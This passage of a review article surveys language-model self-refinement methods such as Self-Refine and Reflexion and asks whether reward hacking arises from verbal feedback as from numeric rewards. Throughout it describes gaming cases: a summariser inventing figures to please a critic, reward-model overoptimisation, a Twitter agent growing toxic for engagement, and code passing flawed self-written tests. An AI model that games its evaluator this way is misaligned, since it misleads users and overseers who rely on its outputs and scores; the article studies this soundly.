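# Verbal Feedback and Numeric Reward in Language-Model Self-Refinement, and Whether Gaming Carries Over

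## What do self-refinement and gaming mean?

Self-refinement is a technique in which a language model revises its own output to improve it. The model writes an answer, receives feedback on it, and uses that feedback to write a new version, for one or more rounds. The model that writes and revises is the generator. The evaluator assesses the generator's work and can be a person, a test program or a language model. One model often fills both roles under two different prompts. Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, are the usual reference points.

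The evaluator limits how good the revisions can be. If its feedback favours something other than quality, the revisions can drift towards that instead, and the generator then gets more favourable feedback without doing better at the task. This is gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming.

### A summary and its critic

Suppose a model, the generator, has to summarise a newspaper article about a town council that voted to close a swimming pool. Its first draft is three sentences long and accurate. A second model, the critic, gives written feedback on whether the summary is thorough, but it sees only the summary and not the article. Its feedback is that the draft should include how the vote split and what the pool cost to run. The article gives neither figure, but the generator adds that the council voted seven to two and that the pool lost £400,000 a year. The critic now rates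 the summary as thorough, although anyone who relies on it is worse off than with the first draft.

The example is invented, but some real critics have this weakness. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had language-model evaluators judge answers with and without the source text. On one benchmark of factual claims, three evaluators reached a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Extra detail can also mislead evaluators. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews studies in which language-model evaluators preferred longer answers more than people do, and in which fake references swayed them. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) adds that a confidently worded factual mistake may still get a high score.

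Not every model has the bias, though. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions, three of five models favoured the padded versions, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter text. So the pool critic is a plausible evaluator, but a different model in the same role might have behaved better.

### Words and numbers

The critic's reply is verbal feedback, meaning feedback in natural language. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts such feedback as verbal whether it comes from the model itself, a person, or an external tool, so an error message from a test program also qualifies. A numeric reward (or scalar reward) is a single number, such as 6 out of 10, or 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A judge is a language model that returns a score or a verdict.

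A numeric score carries little information. A score from 1 to 5 can convey at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and the judge that Kumar and colleagues measured conveyed 1.56 bits because it gave 192 of 298 responses a 5. More importantly, a reader can learn what is wrong with a response from a sentence but not from a score of 3.

Many loops use both written comments and numeric scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edited college application essays, and the evaluator returned comments together with scores from 1 to 10. The generator was given both, so whatever went wrong can't be attributed to the comments alone. Scores can also affect the result without being shown to the generator. For example, a program might pass on only the comments and then keep the highest-scoring draft. To explain a result, one has to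 know both what the generator was given and how outputs were selected.

### Where feedback can act

Given an input x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output y and samples one, so its answer can vary. These probabilities are its policy, written π(y | x). Feedback that has any effect changes the policy, and it can do so in several places.

The nearest is the current conversation. *Context windows*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines a model's context window as all the text the model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. It compares the window to working memory. The context windows of Anthropic's current models hold up to a million tokens (word fragments). When the critic's comment enters the window, the next draft comes from a different policy even though nothing inside the model has changed. Researchers call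 this in-context change.

Feedback can also outlast a conversation as stored text. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes a simple version, in which the model writes a note in one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of the next. Prompt optimisation, the automatic rewriting of a model's standing instructions, also stores feedback as text that the model reads in later conversations.

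The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A weight update changes them so that outputs like the favoured ones become more likely, without a reminder in the prompt.

| Where feedback acts | What changes | How long it lasts | In the pool example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Text in the context window | Until the conversation ends | One summary with invented figures |
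| Stored text | Notes or instructions that later conversations load | Until somebody edits the text | A standing rule to give vote counts and costs |
| Weights | The model's parameters | Until further training | A model that supplies figures unprompted |

One piece of feedback can pass through more than one of these. In an example from Tayal and colleagues, a coding agent repairs a bug, reads the error messages from the tests and revises its patch, all in one conversation. Developers later collect the successful and failed attempts and train the model on them.

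Where gaming occurs affects how much damage it does. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a misleading explanation inside one conversation may spoil one answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of them. But people can read stored text and roll it back, which is much harder with weights.

### The true objective and the proxy

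Let R(x, y) be how good output y is for input x by the standard people care about, and let R̂(x, y) be the measurable signal that stands in for it, the proxy. Averaging each over the inputs the system meets and the outputs it gives yields two objectives for a policy π:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x,y)]$$

J is the true objective and Ĵ ("J-hat") the proxy objective. Write ΔJ and ΔĴ for the change in each from one round of revision, or one step of training, to the next. Wahi's telltale sign of gaming is then

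$$\Delta \hat{J} > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \Delta J < 0$$

In the pool example, the proxy is the critic's approval, which might rise from 5 to 9 out of 10 even as performance on the task falls, with a reader who has the article lowering the summary's score from 7 to 4.

Gaming is a rise in the proxy without an improvement in task performance, which doesn't have to drop. Wahi allows for exploits that raise the proxy and leave task performance unchanged, and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* likewise counts an agent that improves a proxy metric "without improving or even harming the true objective".

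J is an idealisation, so experiments have to approximate it with human graders, hidden tests or some other independent measure. Each of these has its own faults, and a finding of gaming is only as reliable as the measure used. A gap between the judge's scores and that measure is also not enough to show gaming. A judge that adds two points to every score is badly calibrated, but it still ranks all outputs correctly, so optimising for its scores leads to better work.

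Gaming also does not require intent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward, whether or not it finds the best one. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room adds 1 to the true reward, but only the attic adds 1 to the proxy reward. If the robot must choose between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the other two rooms, a search guided by the proxy will choose the attic, for a true reward of 1 instead of 2.

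Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable when any such pair of policies exists, and they prove that this is nearly always the case. When every possible policy is allowed, the only exceptions are proxies that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and cases where either the proxy or the true reward ranks all policies equally. The theorem shows only that a bad pair exists somewhere among all policies. A self-refinement loop visits just a handful of them, so experiments are needed to find out whether it reaches such a pair.

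### Failures that are not gaming

A self-refinement loop can make work worse without any gaming. Kumar and colleagues ran one on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as length or format. An evaluator commented on 1,080 responses without seeing the instructions or their requirements, and the model then revised the responses. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no comments, the share rose to 87%. The comments led the model to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that it had already met, including 185 that the evaluator had wrongly flagged.

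This feedback is useless or even harmful. J fell, but the case would count as gaming only if the evaluator's own verdicts had also improved. Revision sometimes does harm without any feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, simply telling the model to revise made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong.

An evaluator can also be wrong from the start. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the extreme example of a proxy equal to minus the true reward. Optimising it ruins the work, but this would not count as exploiting a loophole, because the proxy was never a reasonable substitute for the true reward. The paper therefore requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, the one in place before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward below the base policy's.

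The pool critic can pass this test. Most details in ordinary first drafts come from the article, so a critic that prefers detailed summaries also tends to prefer good ones. This stops being true once the generator starts making details up. If the critic had also preferred the worse summaries among ordinary drafts, the problem would be a bad critic rather than gaming. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, and Wahi defines gaming more broadly, to include exploits that existed before any optimisation. The suggested remedy is to report how much the gap between proxy and task has grown since the base policy.

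Reward hacking differs from harm to a goal that nobody measured. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) separated reward hacking, where an easy solution meets the objective as written but defeats its intent, from negative side effects, where the objective ignores something that may be harmful to change. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that posts on Twitter to raise engagement. It rereads its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, and both engagement and toxicity rise. If engagement was the goal, the agent achieved it, and the toxicity was a negative side effect.

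The two 2024 papers with a first author named Pan use the phrase "in-context reward hacking" differently. The Twitter paper uses it for side effects, and the essay paper uses it for an evaluator's score diverging from human judgement of the same quality. Only the essay paper's sense is gaming as defined here.

### The pattern in numeric training

Gaming entered the language-model literature through training on numeric rewards. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected human choices between pairs of summaries and trained a reward model, a network that predicts those choices and outputs a score. They then trained a summariser to raise the score. Human raters found the summaries better after a little of this training. With more training, the raters' preference fell but the predicted preference did not, and eventually the score was negatively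 correlated with human judgement. Like the pool critic, the reward model was also biased towards length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the human and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which updates the weights. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n the gold score followed

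$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy has moved from the original, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level by d = α/β. (By the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, only what lies beyond that second point is hacking.) Gao and colleagues chose the formula on runs with n up to 1,000, and it held when they went to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with log d in place of the second d.

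The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the exact curve may not hold for human preferences, though Stiennon and colleagues saw the same shape with real raters. The best-of-n result matters most for self-refinement because best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, which shows that selecting outputs by a flawed score is enough to produce gaming.

### The number or the evaluator

These experiments all used a number produced by a flawed evaluator, so they can't show whether the number or the evaluator caused the damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later studied methods that train a model directly on preferences between pairs of answers, with no separate reward model. The formula from Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs still fitted the results. But a choice between two answers gives only one bit of feedback, which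 is very different from written criticism.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to the evaluator. They argue that any evaluator reduces a complex human goal to a signal that carries less information. A valid proof and a fabricated one may then receive the same score, and optimisation pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. They treat scores from people, models and test programs in much the same way. But their evaluator always outputs a number, so their account leaves open what happens when it outputs a paragraph. Wahi notes that using a single number is not always a problem, since it can rank outputs well on some tasks.

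If gaming comes from reducing an evaluation to a number, written criticism should help, because it can name the fault and point to the evidence. If gaming comes from the evaluator's mistakes, written criticism will pass those on too, and may do so more efficiently than a score. A score of 5 out of 10 would not have shown the generator what was wrong with its pool summary, but the critic's questions identified exactly which facts to invent.

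The cleanest test would keep the evaluator fixed and change only the form of its feedback. Kumar and colleagues did this on 300 IFEval responses. After one round of revision, a bare score from 1 to 5 raised the share of requirements met by 3.6 percentage points. Free text raised it by 5.9 points, as did an instruction to revise with no feedback. These figures all measure J, but whether free text makes gaming more or less likely also depends on how Ĵ changes at the same time.

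## How do Self-Refine and Reflexion work, and do they improve answers?

In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own draft and then rewrites it. In Reflexion, a model that fails a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Both loops can also include a score or a pass-or-fail signal, and much of the later research has been an attempt to separate the effect of the written feedback from that of the signal.

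### The Self-Refine loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single language model to write a draft, criticise it and revise it, with a separate prompt for each step. The method involves no training. Each prompt contains a few worked examples of its step, so the criticism prompt includes sample inputs, outputs and feedback.

Call the model M, the input x and the three prompts p_gen, p_fb and p_refine, and let ‖ mean joining texts end to end. The first draft is

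$$y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

The feedback on draft t comes from the same model under the second prompt:

$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

The next draft is then

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

The revision prompt includes every earlier draft and comment, not just the latest pair, so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes.

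The worked examples steer the model towards feedback that names a specific passage and proposes a concrete change. In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. It then criticized the loop as slow and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, which it used in the next draft.

Self-Refine's loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, which can be a score. When the task was to invent acronyms, a revision could improve one quality and worsen another, so the model also scored its drafts on several qualities, and these scores helped select the output.

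### Large gains on open-ended tasks, almost none in mathematics

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with three models. These are GPT-4's results on six of the tasks. Sentiment reversal means rewriting a positive review as a negative one or vice versa, and constrained generation means writing a text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts.

| Task | Measure (%) | Single draft | Self-Refine |
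|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Acronym generation | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Constrained generation | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code optimisation | Programs optimised | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue figures are shares of a head-to-head comparison and add up to 100, so the 49-point gap shows how much more often the refined replies were preferred, not how much better each reply became. Madaan and colleagues had people compare a subset of outputs blind and also used GPT-4 as a judge. They reported a correlation of 68% to 82% between GPT-4's preferences and human ones, depending on the task.

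In mathematics, GPT-3.5 didn't improve and ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%. The criticism was the weak step, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five percentage points.

The content of the feedback mattered too, though how much depended on the task. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback. On code optimisation, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases from code optimisation and mathematics where the loop failed. In 33% of them the feedback was wrong about where the error was, and in 61% the suggested fix was unsuitable. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

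Madaan and colleagues tested whether Self-Refine does well simply because it gets more tries. They had ChatGPT write four independent drafts, and people still preferred the refined output to all four. This is decent evidence that refinement itself helps on open-ended tasks, but it may mostly improve style. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a study of literary translation by nine models. In that study, refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in how well the translation conveyed the original.

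### The Reflexion loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) designed Reflexion for tasks that a model can attempt several times. The actor, a language model, attempts the task, and the evaluator scores the attempt. The self-reflection model, also a language model, then reads the attempt and its score and writes a reflection, a short account of what went wrong and what to do next time.

Let τ_t be the record of attempt t, including the actor's actions and what happened after each. Write M_e for the evaluator, M_sr for the self-reflection model and mem for the stored reflections. One round is then

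$$r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad sr_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, mem)$$

after which the software adds sr_t to mem and the actor tries again with mem in its prompt. The memory holds only one to three reflections, because the context windows of 2023 were short. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so only the memory changes between attempts.

The score r_t is often just 0 or 1. Reflexion turns this score into verbal feedback, but it also uses the number to determine when to stop the loop and to show the self-reflection model that there is a failure to explain.

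### Two attempts at one function

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. This example is invented, but it follows the procedure in Shinn and colleagues' programming experiments. The model first writes its own tests and may keep up to six. Here it writes two: `[1, 2, 3]` should give 2, and `[5, 5, 3]` should give 3.

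The first attempt is `sorted(numbers)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the second item from the end. It passes the first test but returns 5 on the second, so the signal is 0. The model then writes a reflection saying that the second-last item is wrong when the largest number appears twice, so the function should remove duplicates first. The model receives its old program, the test results and the reflection for the second attempt, and writes `sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`. Both tests pass, the signal is 1 and the loop ends.

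The reflection identified the cause of the failure, but the program is still wrong. It crashes on `[4, 4]` instead of returning `None`, and neither test covers that case.

Reflexion's evaluator differed from task to task, and so did the information that reached the model:

| Loop | Signal about the attempt | What the next attempt receives | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Written feedback, sometimes with scores | All earlier drafts and feedback | A stop signal or the round limit |
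| Reflexion, household tasks | A rule or a model's verdict that the attempt is failing | Up to three reflections | Completion of the task or the trial limit |
| Reflexion, question answering | Match or mismatch with the correct answer | Up to three reflections | A correct answer or three failures in a row |
| Reflexion, programming | Results of self-written tests | The old program, test results and one reflection | A pass on all the self-written tests |

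### Reflexion's results in 2023

ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, such as finding a mug and examining it under a desk lamp. Shinn and colleagues used GPT-3 as the actor. One of their evaluators was a rule that flagged an attempt if the model kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The model completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials with reflections, and Shinn and colleagues reported a 22-percentage-point improvement over the baseline. The baseline model also got a fresh start whenever the rule flagged an attempt, so extra tries don't explain the difference. In one failed attempt, the model picked up a mug from the desk that had the lamp, then went to another desk and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. Its reflection recorded where the lamp was, and the next attempt succeeded.

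HotPotQA consists of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On 100 of them, GPT-4's score rose from 68% to 80% when it had the relevant text and from 39% to 51% when it had to search for it. These gains are harder to interpret because the software checked each answer against the correct one, told the model whether they matched, and let it retry only the questions it had failed, so the score could not fall. Reflections added eight points over simply showing the model its previous attempt, which is a narrower but more informative comparison.

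On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1% in a single attempt and 91.0% with Reflexion, a record at the time. But on WebShop, where a model has to find products in an online shop, Shinn and colleagues saw no sign of improvement after four trials and stopped. Reflexion also didn't help a weaker model, StarChat-beta, which solved 26% of HumanEval with or without reflections.

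### When the model's own tests are wrong

The same model writes both the program and the tests, which are a proxy for correctness. Of the programs that passed all their tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. In those cases the loop stopped and submitted a faulty program, as in the example of the second-largest number. Reflexion solved 77.1% of the MBPP problems, fewer than the 80.1% that GPT-4 solved in a single attempt.

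Bad tests can also fail correct programs. Of the MBPP programs that failed their tests, 59% were correct (40% on HumanEval), so the loop prompted the model to repair working code. Shinn and colleagues consider this less serious than passing an incorrect program, which ends the loop, because the model may recognise the bad test and leave the working code alone.

The MBPP result is good evidence that an imperfect proxy can end a loop too soon, but weaker evidence that revising towards the tests made programs worse. It looks a lot like gaming because a program leaves the loop once it passes its tests, so the share of passing programs can only rise from round to round, yet accuracy ended up below that of single attempts. But a wrong first draft can also pass a weak set of tests by luck, without any optimisation, and the published error rates don't separate first drafts from revisions. The 80.1%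 for single attempts is also a separate baseline, not the accuracy of Reflexion's own first drafts.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) later found the same weakness. On both HumanEval and MBPP, a failed self-written test was more often a false alarm than a real bug. Relying only on the pass-or-fail label reduced the bias from these tests, probably because a detailed failure report from a wrong test steers the model towards the wrong output, whereas a bare "fail" does not. Chen and colleagues also report that tests written alongside wrong code tend to share its mistakes.

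Shinn and colleagues also removed one part of the loop at a time, testing GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. It solved 60% in a single attempt, 52% with reflections but no tests, 60% with tests but no reflections, and 68% with both. They attribute the drop to 52% to harmful edits by a model that couldn't tell when a program was already correct. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the pattern suggests that reflections helped only when tests had first shown that something was wrong.

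### Self-criticism with and without the right answers

Intrinsic self-correction is revision in which the model gets no outside information about its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it with two versions of one procedure. In both, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In the first version, the software checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the second, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

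| Model and benchmark | First answer (%) | Stopping when correct (%) | No outside information, two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when the correct answers controlled the stopping, and every score fell when they didn't. Some simple accounting shows why. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer and b the chance that it breaks a right one. The change in accuracy is

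$$\Delta = (1-a)f - ab$$

If retries stop once an answer is correct, b is zero, so accuracy can't fall however poor the self-criticism is. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had eliminated each wrong answer and guessed randomly among the remaining options, two retries would be expected to raise its score from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that Huang and colleagues measured.

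Without access to the correct answers, revision helps only if the model fixes wrong answers at more than a/(1−a) times the rate at which it breaks right ones, where a is its initial accuracy. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, a is 0.955, so the fix rate would have to be more than 21 times the break rate. That ratio is hard for any critic to reach, and it rises as models become more accurate.

Self-correction sometimes works. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests twice, then noticed the mistake on review and corrected the cost from $18 to $24. But review made correct answers wrong more often than it fixed wrong ones. The wording of the review prompt also matters, since "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo. With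 the best of them, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, but none of the prompts improved accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of Self-Refine's largest gains, the rise from 44.0% to 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues reported for ChatGPT on constrained generation. The original first prompt did not clearly require the model to include all the concepts, but the feedback prompt asked it to find the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the word "ALL" to the first prompt, a single draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and applying Self-Refine to it lowered this to 75.1%. So the original gain came largely from the feedback prompt stating the task more clearly than the first prompt had.

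In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024. They counted a test as fair only if the correction process did not use the correct answers and the first prompt was as good as researchers could reasonably make it. Reflexion's HotPotQA experiments fail the first condition, and Self-Refine's mathematics, coding and dialogue experiments fail the second. Some of Self-Refine's first prompts contained worked examples with wrong labels. Kamoi and colleagues found no major study that met both conditions and showed a model improving its work on general tasks by prompting itself for feedback.

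They did find exceptions. One is a task with an answer whose parts are easy to check, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. Reliable outside feedback from a code interpreter or a search engine also works. They concluded that models can generally act on good feedback but struggle to produce it, which agrees with Madaan and colleagues' own analysis of failures. Tayal and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to gaps in the model's knowledge, which its own feedback can't fill.

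### Newer models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often check themselves along the way, so the 2023 findings might not apply to them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, many of them reasoning models, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged which ones an answer met. The models had up to five turns.

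Without feedback, most models barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and reached only 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the feedback listed the criteria that the last answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. The contrast fits the earlier diagnosis that finding the fault is the hard part. But the feedback consisted of the same criteria that the judge would apply to the next answer, so the second result shows only that models can satisfy an evaluator's criteria when told what they are. It doesn't show whether the answers were better in ways the checklist didn't cover.

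A more favourable picture comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, who chose tasks on which self-correction seemed likely to work. In their SAT task the model has to find values of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution is easy. All five models improved after a second look, with no outside information:

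| Model | First answer (%) | After revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 |

Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the formulas. It did much more damage on tasks that are harder to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but made 9.3% wrong, for a net gain of about one percentage point. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

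These results provide limited evidence about verbal feedback. The largest gains, on SAT, did not depend on a separate critique, because the prompt asked the model to revisit its answer without writing one first. Stav and colleagues also compared two passes with one pass, not with two independent attempts, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. More computation doesn't always help, though. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models tend to self-correct less accurately as their reasoning gets longer.

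Chen and colleagues sum up the field's experience as "no external signal, no reliable improvement" and note that papers on purely intrinsic self-correction have become rare. The SAT results show that this rule is slightly too strong, because a model doesn't need outside information when it can easily check the answer itself. For most of the open-ended work on which people want written criticism, though, the model can't easily do that.

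### Training a model to correct itself

Models can also be trained to self-correct. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, began with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because revision corrected 4.6% of all answers but changed another 15.8% from right to wrong.

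Training the model to imitate corrections didn't solve the problem. After training on its own successful corrections, its accuracy on the second attempt was 41.2%. Training on wrong answers paired with right ones produced a gain of 1.8 points between attempts. When the paired data also included right answers that stayed unchanged, the model learned to leave all its answers as they were, and the gain was zero.

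Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning in two stages. The first rewarded correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model, so that the model couldn't succeed just by improving its first answer and repeating it. The second rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for progress between them. Second attempts scored 11.2 points lower than first attempts before training and 4.4 points higher afterward. In one example, the trained model first calculated the remainder of 192 divided by 7 as 1. After a standard instruction that there might be an error, with no hint of where, it gave the correct remainder of 3.

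The trained model needs no answer checker in use. During training, however, the reward came from comparing its answers with known solutions, so this method too depends on a numeric signal, and it requires problems with checkable answers.

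## How do loops driven by a numeric reward differ?

A written comment helps only if the generator reads it, but a number can drive a loop in three ways. A program can use scores to choose among finished outputs, the generator can read its earlier attempts alongside their scores, or a training algorithm can use the scores to adjust the model's weights. These loops differ in how much the model has to work out for itself.

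### Choosing among finished outputs

The simplest numeric loop is best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues also used. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define its result as the highest-scoring of n independent outputs:

$$y^* = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}{\arg\max}\ \hat{R}(x,y)$$

The numeric reward only determines which draft the user receives. The model never sees it, so its hundredth draft is no better on average than its first. The gain comes from having more drafts to choose from. If each draft has a chance p of being correct, at least one of n drafts is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

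In practice the gain from repeated attempts is smaller. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 solved 5% of 100 puzzles in a single attempt. If each attempt had a 5% chance of solving any puzzle, 25 attempts would solve about 72% of the puzzles. With 25 attempts and an exact checker to pick out correct answers, GPT-4 solved only 42%, because some puzzles are much harder for it than others.

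An imperfect evaluator also leads to what Khalaf and colleagues call the winner's curse. The top-scoring draft tends to be one that the evaluator overrates, just as the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who overestimated the item most. If one of twenty pool summaries contained an invented vote count, a judge that favored detail as the pool critic did would pick it. But best-of-n can select only errors that arise by chance, whereas the critic's comments prompted the generator to make them.

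Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Gao and colleagues measured a rise followed by a fall.

### Showing the model its scores

A model can also read its scores. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this in-context reinforcement learning. After each attempt, the software stores the output with its score. The next prompt contains the stored attempts, each with its score labelled "Reward", followed by the task and an instruction. The instruction is either to explore, by writing a response completely different from all the earlier ones, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. One version of the loop alternates between the two, and another lets the model choose.

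Here the number changes the text in the context window, and the model has to work out what separates high-scoring attempts from low-scoring ones. One Game of 24 prompt has the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. A stored attempt adds 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracts 13 to get 6, then adds 4 to get 10. The steps score 3, 3 and 0, where 3 means that 24 can still be reached. The scores show that the last step was the mistake, but the model has to discover for itself that it should have multiplied 6 by 4.

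### Changing the weights

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper, and an evaluator gives each a reward r_i. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers and A_i is the advantage of answer i. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

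If the model writes four answers and only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in the right answer gets the same 1.73, even those in a false start that the answer later corrected. The model doesn't have to interpret the number, but the number doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The difference shows up only over many answers, as good steps appear more often in the successful ones.

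If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the learning signal weakens. When rewards are pass-or-fail and each answer passes with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers would give it no learning signal.

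*DeepSeekMath* reports better results from scoring each step than from scoring only the finished answer. It also reports that training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers, but not the share of problems the model solved at least once in several tries. Training had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, which is close to what best-of-n achieves by selection.

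### The case for words

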